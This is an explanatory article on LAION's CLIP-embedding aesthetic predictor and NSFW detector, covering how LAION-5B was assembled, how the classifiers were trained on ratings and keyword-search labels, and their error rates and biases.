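# Aesthetic and safety classifiers on CLIP embeddings as filters for image-generator training data

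## How web images become training data, and what a CLIP embedding is

Aesthetic and safety classifiers are small models that score images. Developers of image generators, which produce images from text prompts, use the scores to decide which web images to include in the training data. Stable Diffusion, a well-known open generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion web image addresses with captions. LAION, the German non-profit that released the list in 2022, also built two classifiers. Its aesthetic predictor estimates the rating from 1 to 10 that people would give an image, and its NSFW ("not safe for work") detector estimates whether an image is pornographic or sexualised. Both take as input a CLIP embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model called CLIP produces from an image. They don't see the image itself, so they can't detect anything that the embedding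 leaves out.

Filters of this kind are still in use. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) ran an NSFW classifier, an aesthetic scorer and a watermark detector over its training images. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) trained on 137 million image-text pairs, drawn largely from LAION's English subset and a similar collection, COYO-700M, and heavily filtered by much the same criteria.

### Why a generator needs so many images

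An image generator learns to draw a thing from captioned pictures of it, and it needs many of them. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five large training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 generators. Performance rose linearly only when the number of examples rose exponentially. If going from a hundred pictures of herons to a thousand improves a generator's herons by some amount, the next improvement of that size takes ten thousand pictures. The main measure for the generators was an automatic aesthetic score, which doesn't directly measure whether a heron looks like a heron, but the trend was similar for human ratings. Most concepts were rare in all five sets, so a training set has to be enormous to include even a few hundred examples of each rare concept.

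Developers start with billions of images. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports filtering roughly 10 billion pairs down to 1.3 billion. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a cut from about 5 billion images to 3 billion, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a filtered pool of 0.6 billion.

*Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp) calculates that one person working full-time would need 781 years to view every image in LAION-5B at one second each. A thousand people would need a little over nine months, and would have to start again for each new question about the images. Volunteers built the dataset, and LAION employed no crowdworkers. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) calls human control at this scale "intractable" and gives that as the reason for leaving the selection to a model.

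### From Common Crawl to a list of candidates

LAION's volunteers started with files from Common Crawl, which has archived the public web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. They searched the files for HTML image tags with alternative text, or alt text, which a screen reader speaks or a browser displays in place of a picture. The alt text served as a free caption for each image. A language detector then sorted the captions into English, other languages, and those with no clear language, which were often names of products and places.

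Alt text is often a poor caption. Buschek and Thorp found that website owners often write it for search engines, and that a few sites supply a great deal of it. Pinterest accounts for nearly 155 million pairs in the finished list, about one in forty, and Shopify for another 140 million. SlidePlayer, which hosts presentations, seems to fill in the text automatically from the slides. More recent developers have partly replaced alt text. The MOSS-Image team mixes original and machine-written captions in a ratio of 20 to 80.

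About 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the pictures, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 50 billion links take around five months, which fits the dates Schuhmann and colleagues give, September 2021 to January 2022. The volunteers dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with repeated links and oversized files that might crash the system. LAION then used CLIP to check whether the text was related to the picture, which none of these earlier checks tested.

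### What CLIP does

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The researchers collected the pairs by searching for 500,000 different words and phrases. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both encoders. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Embeddings have 512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14, whose embeddings LAION's two classifiers take as input.

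Training is a matching game. The two encoders receive a batch of N images and their N captions, and the training program compares every image with every caption. That makes N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. The program then adjusts both encoders so that real pairs score high and wrong ones low. With s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

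where τ, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption among all those in the batch. A matching term runs the other way, from each caption to all the images, and the program averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held over a billion wrong pairings. To separate a caption from 32,767 rivals, the encoders have to register the sort of thing captions mention, which includes objects and places but also lettering, lighting and style.

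The similarity s is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and is 0 when the embeddings are at a right angle. For example, suppose that embeddings have three numbers, and that a photograph of a dog on a beach has the embedding (3, 4, 0) and the caption "dog by the sea" has (4, 3, 0). Their dot product is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The caption "quarterly sales", at (0, 0, 5), has a dot product of 0 with the photograph, so their similarity is 0. Doubling every number in a caption's embedding doesn't change its similarity to the photograph, because similarity depends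 only on direction.

Real scores are far lower than 0.96. According to Buschek and Thorp, only 22,645 pairs in all of LAION-5B score above 0.5, and the highest scores go mostly to pictures that contain their own caption as lettering. A similarity of 0.28 is therefore a fairly good match by CLIP's standards, and LAION set it as the minimum for English pairs. For pairs in other languages, which LAION scored with a multilingual version of CLIP, the minimum was 0.26. These thresholds removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Just under 6 billion remained: 2.32 billion with English captions, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language. LAION published the image addresses, captions and scores, and users had to download the images themselves.

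Accounts differ on how LAION chose the similarity cutoffs of 0.28 and 0.26. Beaumont (2022) writes in *LAION-5B*, the announcement on LAION's website, that people chose the values after inspecting test results. Buschek and Thorp write that LAION trained a model on sample data and compared it with standard benchmarks. Beaumont helped build the dataset, so his account probably deserves more weight. About 16% of the pairs lie within 0.01 of their cutoff, so raising the cutoffs by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs. Similarity cutoffs remain in use. *Z-Image* (2025) describes discarding pairs that score low on a Chinese version of CLIP.

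### Why a few labels can be enough

The similarity cut tests only whether words and picture belong together. Whether people would like the picture, or whether it is pornographic, is a different matter, and here someone has to supply human judgements. Training a network from raw pixels takes a great many of them, because the network must learn to pick out edges, faces and light before it can learn anything about beauty. CLIP has learned those things already from captions, without anyone labelling images for the purpose. What remains to fit is a head, a small model on top of fixed embeddings that outputs a score. In the simplest case

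score = w · x + b

where x is the embedding, w a list of weights and b a constant. For a ViT-L/14 embedding that makes 769 numbers to learn, against hundreds of millions in the encoder.

Radford and colleagues measured how many labelled examples a linear classifier on CLIP's features needs to match CLIP used without labels, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names. The linear classifier needed no more than about five examples per class in half of their datasets, and an estimated 184 in the hardest case. Classifiers trained on the full training sets mostly outperformed CLIP without labels by 10 to 25%.

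CLIP embeddings also contain information about how much people like a picture. Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, fitted a linear regression with 768 weights to predict the average ratings that users of a photography website had given to pictures. Its ranking of new photographs correlated with the users' ranking at 0.683 (Spearman's coefficient, where 1 means identical order). The same regression on features from a network trained to name objects reached 0.574, and retraining that whole network reached only 0.660. Retraining all of CLIP reached 0.731, so the regression alone achieved most of that correlation. The amount of training data does not explain CLIP's advantage, since versions trained on 12 and 15 million captioned images also beat a comparable object-naming network trained on 14 million. These results are better evidence that a small head is enough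 than that a few labels are, because the regression was trained on nearly 230,000 rated photographs.

Aesthetic scoring can even work without labels. Hentschel and colleagues took each photograph's similarity to prompts containing "outstanding" and subtracted its similarity to prompts containing "horrible". This gave a correlation of 0.539 once the prompts also named possible contents. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) filters training images in a similar way, with a newer encoder, SigLIP 2, and prompts such as "a beautiful high quality photograph".

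A head trained on few labels may learn the wrong rule. Radford and colleagues point out that a single picture contains many things at once, so a handful of examples fits many different rules. High accuracy on one image collection also may not carry over to others. When Radford's team fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy there rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Average accuracy across seven other collections fell slightly, and accuracy on a set of artistic renditions fell by 4.7 points. A head trained on one website's photographs may behave differently on the rest of the web.

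### One expensive step, then cheap ones

Computing the embeddings takes most of the computation. ViT-L/14 processes 312 images per second on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so LAION needed about a week to process 5.85 billion images on 32 A100s. The embeddings take up 9 terabytes. Once they are stored, applying a linear head takes 768 multiplications per image, which is faster than reading the embeddings from disk. Anyone who wants a new filter can train a head in a morning and apply it to billions of images without opening the image files. LAION put the embeddings online for this kind of use.

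A head can use only what CLIP has encoded, and some information is lost before CLIP processes the image. Both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, and the usual preparation, which Hentschel and colleagues describe, shrinks the image and crops it to the central square. A widescreen frame of 1920 by 1080 loses 44% of its area this way. If the explicit part of such an image, or the part that spoils its composition, lies near the left or right edge, no head can detect it.

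It is harder to tell whether some other weaknesses come from the embedding or the text prompts. Given only class names, CLIP classifies just 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a simple classifier on raw pixels. A linear classifier on CLIP's features gets 99.2%, so the embedding contained the information but the text prompts didn't extract it. For counting objects, however, performance stayed low even with a fitted classifier. Poor performance with prompts therefore doesn't prove that a head will fail, and each new head needs its own test. CLIP also learned social biases from its unfiltered training pairs, and Schuhmann and colleagues accept that a dataset selected with CLIP inherits the model's flaws.

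### How to count a filter's errors

A filter keeps or drops each image depending on whether the head's score is above a threshold. An aesthetic filter keeps the images above its threshold. The NSFW detector outputs a score called punsafe, which runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning unsafe, so the filter drops images above the threshold. Beaumont reports that the detector flags about 3% of LAION-5B at a threshold of 0.5.

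An early LAION detector, which the team later replaced, illustrates the errors. Schuhmann and colleagues report that in tests it caught 96.45% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of harmless ones. For a hypothetical batch of 100,000 images, 3,000 of them unsafe, those rates give the following counts.

| | Flagged and dropped | Passed and kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2,894 | 106 | 3,000 |
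| Harmless | 7,721 | 89,279 | 97,000 |
| Total | 10,615 | 89,385 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the detector wrongly flags, here 7,721 of 97,000, or 8%. A false negative is an unsafe image that passes as safe, and there are 106. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, here 2,894 of 10,615, or 27%. The keep rate is the share of a given kind of image that survives the filter, here 92% for harmless images and 3.5% for unsafe ones. It can be calculated for any kind of image, such as paintings or photographs of women. This makes it more useful for the aesthetic predictor, since nobody can say which images that predictor should have kept.

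Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe images are. LAION tested this detector on 3,000 unsafe images and 2,000 harmless ones, and on that mixture the same two rates give a precision of 95%. In the imaginary batch, where unsafe images are as rare as they seem to be on the web, nearly three-quarters of the images the detector removes are harmless.

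## The aesthetic predictor: whose ratings it learned and how it scores an image

LAION's aesthetic predictor follows a method that Katherine Crowson had already made public. In December 2021 Crowson, a programmer who worked on AI art and posted as RiversHaveWings (2021), computed CLIP embeddings for about 220,000 photographs from AVA, the collection of rated photographs that Hentschel and colleagues later used too. She then fitted a linear regression to predict a photograph's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, from its embedding. The regression gave her a direction in embedding space, which she used not to filter images but to move a generator's output towards greater "aestheticness", as she called it.

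### V1: a few thousand ratings of AI-made images

For V1, LAION kept the linear regression but trained it on AI-made images instead of photographs. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, reports 5,000 training examples, each an image paired with a rating. The images came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a collection of pictures that volunteers had made with early generators and then rated. Schuhmann reports that the raters answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" V1 is a linear head with 769 parameters on ViT-L/14 embeddings, so LAION had six or seven ratings per parameter.

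V1 of the aesthetic predictor learned from a few thousand ratings (4,000 on a scale of 0 to 10, according to LAION's page for V1). V2 learned from more than 400,000 images, and it matters most for generators because its scores were used to select the training data for the first Stable Diffusion.

Crowson also moved on to SAC, publishing regressions trained on its ratings in *simulacra-aesthetic-models* (as crowsonkb). She suggested using them to remove "obviously poor quality images" before training. This is a modest use, because a model can be good at spotting the worst images without being able to pick out the best.

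### V2's three sources of ratings

Schuhmann's announcement describes V2's training data in a few lines. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the rest from code repositories, the datasets and a YouTube video in which Schuhmann explains how he made the predictor. The video doesn't appear in YouTube's search results, and the researchers found it through an old message on LAION's Discord server. They counted 428,632 training images from three sources.

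| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| What they rated | Contest photographs | AI-made images | Web images, chiefly logos |
| What the rating measures | Quality as an entry on a set theme | Liking | Liking |

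*AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collected its photographs and votes from DPChallenge, where members enter pictures in themed contests and vote on each other's entries. Each photograph has 78 to 549 votes. The voters were amateur and professional photographers, whom Murray and colleagues credit with "a practiced eye". Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the US, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged enthusiasts from small American cities.

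AVA has a narrow range of voters, but no small group of them decides its averages. Those 50 people had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Even if every review were an AVA vote, they would account for only about a seventh of AVA's roughly 54 million votes.

**Simulacra Aesthetic Captions.** John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, ran a Discord bot that turned users' prompts into images and let them rate the results. Taylor and colleagues report that the 50 most active users gave 87.4% of all ratings, or about 3,000 each. The dataset's documentation describes the participants as mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, and warns that their taste will lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". It also assumes that most of them lived in the United States and Europe, though nobody surveyed them.

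Schuhmann added **LAION-Logos** to help the predictor distinguish attractive lettering from ugly lettering. Eighteen volunteers rated the images. The only documentation is one sentence, and the announcement doesn't link to the data. LAION-Logos is the only source whose images came from LAION-5B, so about 94% of V2's training images were contest photographs or AI-made pictures, although the predictor was meant to sort web images of all kinds, including product shots, slides and holiday snaps.

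### How much each rater counts

V2's training gives every image the same weight, however many people rated it. An AVA image's label comes from about 210 votes, but a SAC image's label often comes from one rating, so a SAC rating has roughly 175 times the influence of an AVA vote. SAC supplies 34% of the images, and 50 people gave 87.4% of SAC's ratings. If their ratings were spread over the images in the same way as everyone else's, those 50 people determined about 30% of what V2 learned to predict.

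In his video, Schuhmann says that by his own taste it was best to "just have every dataset once in the training data". He probably means that he didn't repeat the smaller datasets to give them more weight. In that case each dataset's influence is proportional to its size, and AVA counts nearly ten times as much as LAION-Logos. Taylor and colleagues instead take him to mean that he gave the three datasets equal weight.

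LAION's own figures for V2 differ from those in the table. Schuhmann gives a rounded 250,000 photographs for AVA. For SAC he gives 176,000, which is the number of ratings, not images. Biderman's official description, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, lists over 238,000 images and over 176,000 ratings. Many images never received a rating, and some received several. The 146,372 rated images averaged 1.2 ratings each, which comes to about 176,000. Buschek and Thorp mistakenly describe the 176,000 as the top-scoring images in SAC, which would mean that V2 learned nothing from bad AI pictures.

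The gap for LAION-Logos is harder to explain. Schuhmann announced 15,000 images, but the dataset he published, *aesthetic-logo-ratings*, has about 26,700 rows. The volunteers may have kept rating logos after he trained V2. If so, he trained it on only 15,000 of the logos, and they made up closer to 4% of its training images than 6%.

### Liking a picture and voting in a contest

Schuhmann describes the predictor as estimating how people answered when asked how much they liked an image. Raters for SAC and LAION-Logos did answer that question, but DPChallenge voters had a different task. They scored entries in contests with themes such as "Skyscape" or "Faceless", where the entries with the highest averages win prizes. A good photograph that ignores the theme may therefore score poorly.

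Murray and colleagues found signs that voters took the themes seriously. Voters disagreed less in contests with no theme, called free studies, which made up 11 of the 20 contests with the least disagreement. This is probably because voters in themed contests also disagree about how well an entry fits the theme.

Contest themes also shift the average scores. The lowest-scoring contests included "At Rest" (4.75), "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80) and "Pain" (4.82). V2 receives the votes without the themes, so a photograph entered under "Fear" appears slightly worse in the training data. From enough of these examples, the predictor could learn to score gloomy pictures lower. Murray and colleagues had warned that without the context of the votes, it is hard to know what a model trained on them "really" measures.

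The effect is probably modest. The lowest contest average is only three-quarters of a point below the middle of the scale, and weaker entries may explain part of that gap. Who enters a contest does seem to affect its average, since two contests open only to previous winners were among the five with the highest averages. Still, a difference of three-quarters of a point is enough to move an image across a threshold.

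When people rate how much they like a picture, they may be responding to what it shows. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, had crowdworkers judge pictures of buildings to compare LAION's question about liking with other measures of aesthetics, such as asking for a picture's "aesthetic value" or having people choose between two pictures. LAION's question did as well as these alternatives, and better than asking people to rank the pictures. But she found no significant difference between how much people liked a picture and how much they liked its content, though her samples were small and could have missed one. If the two are hard to separate, a predictor trained on liking will favour some subjects over others, regardless of how well they are photographed.

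### The scoring formula

To score an image, V2's program divides the image's 768-number CLIP embedding x by the embedding's length. This gives an embedding e that points in the same direction and has length 1. The program then applies the formula for a linear head, with e in place of x:

score = w · e + b

Because e has length 1, w · e equals |w| cos θ, where θ is the angle between e and w. V2's score therefore depends on how closely an image's embedding points in the fixed direction of w. Crowson had used this kind of direction to improve generated pictures.

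A formula this simple can't make one feature's effect on the score depend on another feature. Suppose blur changes e in a way that lowers a passport photograph's score by half a point. The same change in e lowers the score of a long-exposure picture of a waterfall by the same amount, although blur is what makes such pictures attractive. The predictor can treat the two cases differently only if CLIP already encodes the two kinds of blur differently.

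V2's code looks more complicated than this. Its documentation, copied in *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, describes a "simple neural net", and MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a network of several layers. In the version of the code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, five layers turn the 768 numbers into 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and 1. Such a network normally has a nonlinear step between layers, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. V2's code includes ReLU lines, but they are commented out, so they don't run.

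Without those steps, the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. A toy version with three-number embeddings shows why. Take the photograph of a dog on a beach from the previous section, with the embedding (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so e = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the first layer compute two numbers from e:

h₁ = 2e₁ + e₂ + 1

h₂ = e₂ − e₃

and let the second layer combine them:

score = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2

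For the dog, h₁ = 1.2 + 0.8 + 1 = 3 and h₂ = 0.8, so the score is 3 + 1.6 + 2 = 6.6. Substituting the first layer into the second gives a single formula:

score = (2e₁ + e₂ + 1) + 2(e₂ − e₃) + 2 = 2e₁ + 3e₂ − 2e₃ + 3

This is w · e + b with w = (2, 3, −2) and b = 3, and for the dog it again gives 1.2 + 2.4 + 3 = 6.6. The two layers have 11 adjustable numbers and the single formula has 4, but their scores match for every possible image.

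Adding ReLU after the first layer would break this agreement, because no single choice of w and b would reproduce the network's scores for all images. For example, if a picture of a sales chart has e = (0, 0, 1), then h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, and its score without ReLU is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. With ReLU, h₂ becomes 0 and the score rises to 3, while the dog picture's score stays at 6.6.

The same substitution works for V2's five layers. Writing W₁ to W₅ for their tables of weights,

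w = W₅W₄W₃W₂W₁

and all the constants combine into b. The layers contain 787,456 + 131,200 + 8,256 + 1,040 + 17 = 927,969 numbers, which matches the 928,000 parameters listed for a converted copy of the model, ttj's *sac-logos-ava1-l14-linearMSE*. Multiplied out, they come to 768 weights and one constant, exactly as many as in V1. The released file takes up 3.71 megabytes, and an equivalent one would need about 3 kilobytes.

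The layers may still have affected training, because the code applies dropout between some of them. It randomly sets 10% or 20% of the values there to zero, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on any one value. The resulting weights may differ somewhat from those of an ordinary regression, but the model is still a linear formula, and dropout is switched off when it scores images.

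### What the training rewards and what averaging discards

Training adjusts the weights to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (w · eᵢ + b − r̄ᵢ)²

Here N is the number of images and r̄ᵢ is the average rating of image i. Squaring makes an error of two points count four times as much as an error of one. When the embedding gives little indication of an image's rating, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is therefore the average rating of images with similar embeddings.

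The average leaves out how much the raters disagreed. For an image with ratings r₁ to rₙ and a predicted score s,

(1/n) Σⱼ (s − rⱼ)² = (s − r̄)² + variance of the ratings

The variance doesn't depend on s, so the best score for the image is r̄ whether the voters agreed or split into two camps. *AVA-Huggingface*, a copy of the dataset with its vote counts, includes a photograph with 263 votes, of which 14 were 10s and 18 were 4 or lower. Training uses only the average, 6.75.

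Murray and colleagues found that photographs with divided votes were often unconventional in style or subject. One entry in the "Faceless" challenge averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, so votes typically fell more than two points from the average. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. A dull but competent photograph can have the same average, in which case V2 learns the same number from both.

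Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?* (2023), measured how well average scores predict individual preferences. They showed 165 people pairs of photographs from AADB, another rated collection, and asked which they enjoyed more, with the option of expressing no preference. The published averages matched one participant's answers 57.5% of the time and another's only 28.75%, and did worse than random guessing for 12 people. AADB's raters had judged aesthetic quality rather than enjoyment, which may explain some of the mismatch. But new scores based on the study participants' choices matched individuals only 50% to 79% of the time. Any single ranking will suit some people much better than others, and demographic details didn't predict whom it would suit.

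Goree and colleagues also noticed that people don't agree on what an 8 out of 10 means. This hardly matters in AVA, because generous and harsh voters largely cancel out over 210 votes. If individual votes typically fall 1.5 points from an image's average, as they do for the photograph with 263 votes, the average of 210 votes is accurate to about 0.1. A single SAC rating is off by about 1.5. Random errors of that size do little harm over 146,372 images, but if the 50 people who gave most of the ratings share a preference, it won't cancel out however many images they rate.

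The change in training data also changed what a given score means. By LAION's published counts, V1 scored about 15% of the English-captioned images at 6 or higher and V2 only about 0.5%, so a threshold of 6 keeps about 30 times as many images with V1 as with V2. The contest photographs are probably the main reason. People enter pictures they are proud of, so few are terrible, and averages over hundreds of votes rarely come near 1 or 10. AI-made images from early 2022 ranged from unrecognisable to striking, and single ratings use the whole scale. V1 also had so few ratings per weight that overfitting may have widened its scores further.

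### Choosing the final version by eye

Schuhmann trained several networks with different numbers of layers and different nonlinear steps. Some of those with ReLU had slightly lower error than the linear model, but he released the linear model because, in his "subjective view", it gave the most visually appealing results when ranking the images of LAION-5B. He also relied on visual inspection to decide how to combine the three datasets.

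Comparing the models by looking at how each one sorted LAION-5B was defensible, because it at least tested them on web images, which the predictor was meant for. Schuhmann could compute an error only on images that had ratings, and nearly all of those were contest photographs or AI-made pictures. A more flexible network can lower its error by learning patterns that hold only in the rated sets. For example, it might learn to tell a contest photograph from a logo and adjust its prediction to the usual rating for each set, which would be useless for ranking two web images.

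He also lost little accuracy by choosing a linear model. When Hentschel and colleagues had their models sort AVA photographs into good and bad, the linear regression was right 80.0% of the time and the fully retrained CLIP 81.6%. Because the far more powerful model did only slightly better, a slightly higher error is weak evidence against using a linear one.

Schuhmann's way of choosing the model was weak. There is no record of which images he looked at or how the rival rankings differed. One person judging by eye is also unlikely to notice the absence of pictures he doesn't care for. In an afternoon, he could have shown a dozen people the top images from two models, without saying which was which, and asked which set they preferred. Repeating his comparison now would require retraining the rival models. Judging by the file names in camenduru's copy of the repository, *improved-aesthetic-predictor*,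 he released a ReLU model trained on AVA and the logos, but none trained on all three sources.

The predictor's scores come from fitting other people's ratings of hundreds of thousands of images, so Taylor and colleagues overstate Schuhmann's influence on the scores when they conclude that he designed the predictor to his own taste. He used his taste to choose between models with nearly equal errors. It may have mattered more in the choice of datasets, because leaving out SAC, for example, would have removed a third of the training images and nearly all the influence of its 50 most active raters.

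Schuhmann seems to have regarded V2 as a first attempt. In the video he encourages others to try newer CLIP models and larger sets of ratings. He also asks for volunteers to reproduce his data preparation, because he can no longer find some of the code. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

Offerman independently checked the result by comparing the predictor's scores with her participants' ratings of a small set of building images. The scores and ratings partly agreed, and the clearest mismatches came at the extremes of the scale. If this pattern holds for other subjects and larger sets of images, the predictor is least reliable among the very high scores that the strictest filters select.

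## The NSFW detector: how it was labelled, trained and tested

The NSFW detector was trained mostly on automatic labels, whereas people had rated every image used to train V2 of the aesthetic predictor. LAION ran keyword searches on an older collection and labelled each image according to the keyword that had found it.

The older LAION-400M, a list of 400 million image-text pairs, had safety tags with only three values, "UNLIKELY", "UNSURE" and "NSFW", according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues instead published a score between 0 and 1, which lets users choose their own threshold. They tried to remove illegal images but kept other sexual content, along with its scores. They built their own detector rather than use a commercial one because they wanted every part of the project to be open source.

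### Labels from a keyword search

Schuhmann and colleagues searched for images using keywords related to five classes. The search turns each keyword into a CLIP embedding and returns the images whose embeddings are closest to it. They added art from WikiArt, an online art collection, and harmless pictures from Danbooru, a site for anime art, to the "drawing" class. They put explicit pictures from Danbooru in the "hentai" (pornographic anime) class. They then merged the five classes into two.

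| Class | Images | Share | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 369,507 | 54% | Safe |
| Drawing | 39,026 | 6% | Safe |
| Porn | 207,969 | 30% | Unsafe |
| Sexy | 37,914 | 6% | Unsafe |
| Hentai | 28,134 | 4% | Unsafe |
| Total | 682,550 | 100% | |

Only the drawing and hentai classes contain images from the two art sites, so keyword searches supplied at least 90% of the images. In the detector's documentation, Schuhmann (2022) calls the training data "not fully manually annotated", which suggests that someone checked part of it by hand.

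LAION could have labelled all 682,550 images by hand. At one second per image, this would take one person about 190 hours, or five working weeks. Sparing people that work is a reasonable motive for not doing so, though. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) cites research showing that viewing this kind of material harms annotators' mental health.

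Merging the categories removes the distinction between a lingerie advert and hard-core pornography, since both count as unsafe. Punsafe is the detector's estimate of the probability that an image is unsafe, so an image with a punsafe of 0.6 isn't necessarily milder than one with 0.9.

The "sexy" class is the hardest to define. Akyon and Temizel (2023), in *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification*, compared two other datasets with a class of that name. In one it covers bikinis, lingerie, cleavage and explicit nudity, while in the other it excludes explicit nudity. Schuhmann and colleagues don't list their keywords, so it is unclear what LAION's class covers.

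### How CLIP's associations become labels

Labels made this way record which images CLIP associates with a keyword. If CLIP places a photograph of a woman in a summer dress close to the keyword "sexy", the photograph enters the training data as unsafe, even if a person would consider it safe. The detector then trains on the photograph's CLIP embedding and learns to classify similar images as unsafe.

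A little algebra shows how circular this is. Let e be the embedding of an image and q the embedding of a keyword, both with length 1. Their cosine similarity is q · e, so a search for all images with a similarity above t returns those for which

q · e − t > 0

This is already a linear head, with w = q and b = −t. A head trained on the results of one search could reproduce the labels perfectly by copying the keyword's embedding. High accuracy on these labels would then not be evidence that the labels were right.

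LAION's case is less extreme, because the team used many keywords. Also, the detector takes embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14 as input, and the team may have searched with a smaller version of CLIP. But OpenAI trained the different versions on the same kind of data, so they probably share most of their associations.

CLIP associates some harmless text with sexual imagery. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) adjusted images until their CLIP embeddings matched a given text. Prompts such as "A beautiful landscape", and the names of celebrities, sometimes produced sexual images. For celebrity names, this happened much less with a CLIP model trained on LAION's data than with OpenAI's. The experiment used artificial images, whereas LAION's searches returned real ones, so it doesn't show how many of LAION's labels were wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on CLIP to judge what is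 sexual.

The labelling can also miss explicit images. If CLIP doesn't connect an explicit image with any of the sexual keywords, the image never receives an unsafe label, and a search for a neutral term may even return it as a safe example. More training on the same labels would only reinforce the mistake.

LAION's informal check of the detector was circular too. Schuhmann and colleagues report that the safety tags removed almost all unsafe results from LAION's search page, which made them confident that a generator trained on the data wouldn't produce unexpectedly unsafe images. But the search page finds images by their CLIP embeddings, so searching for a sexual word brings up the kind of image that the detector had learned to recognise. Explicit images whose embeddings don't reflect their content are unlikely to appear in such a search. A real test needs human labels, and LAION also made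 a test that had them.

### 682,000 training images or 242,000?

Sources differ on the size of the training set. Leu and colleagues give about 242,000 samples for the released detector and note that LAION doesn't explain how it chose them. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for comparing ways to filter image-text data, gives 682,000.

LAION's description doesn't make clear which images the CLIP-based detector was trained on. Schuhmann and colleagues introduce the 682,000 images as its training data, but then describe only how they trained an earlier classifier on them. They later mention a training set that they enlarged with search results, but don't give its size. The released detector may have been trained on that set.

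LAION can't have reached 242,000 just by leaving out some of the five classes, because no combination of whole classes adds up to that number. Perhaps Leu and colleagues counted the embeddings in the training file that LAION put online, which could be a sample of the 682,000 or a separate collection. The published accounts don't explain the difference, so nobody outside LAION can say with confidence which images the detector learned from. Even 242,000 examples is a lot for a small classifier head, so accuracy probably didn't suffer much.

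### The network

The released detector is a small neural network built with Autokeras, a program that tries out network designs automatically. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw* documents a version based on it. Four layers turn the 768 numbers of the embedding into 64, then 512, 256 and 1, which takes

49,216 + 33,280 + 131,328 + 257 = 214,081

adjustable numbers. That is less than a quarter of the number in V2 of the aesthetic predictor. Unlike V2, though, this network does run its ReLU steps, so it can make the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, it could learn to raise the score for bare skin in a photograph but not in a picture of a marble statue, if its training data contained enough statues.

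The last layer outputs a number z, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. A sigmoid function converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

punsafe = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A z of 0 gives a punsafe of 0.5, a z of 3 gives 0.95, and a z of −3 gives 0.05.

### Two classifiers with similar results

LAION trained two NSFW classifiers, and their results are easy to confuse because the main figure for each is about 96%. The first was the early detector from the example of error counts. It was an EfficientNet, an image-recognition network that takes the picture itself as input. The second, which produced the punsafe scores in LAION-5B, is a classifier head that takes CLIP embeddings as input.

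| | EfficientNet classifier | CLIP head |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The image | ViT-L/14 embedding |
| Output | One of five classes, merged into two | punsafe |
| Hand-checked test set | 3,000 unsafe and 2,000 safe images | 3,000 images, balanced |
| Reported result | Caught 96.45% of unsafe images, wrongly flagged 7.96% of safe ones | 96.1% accuracy |

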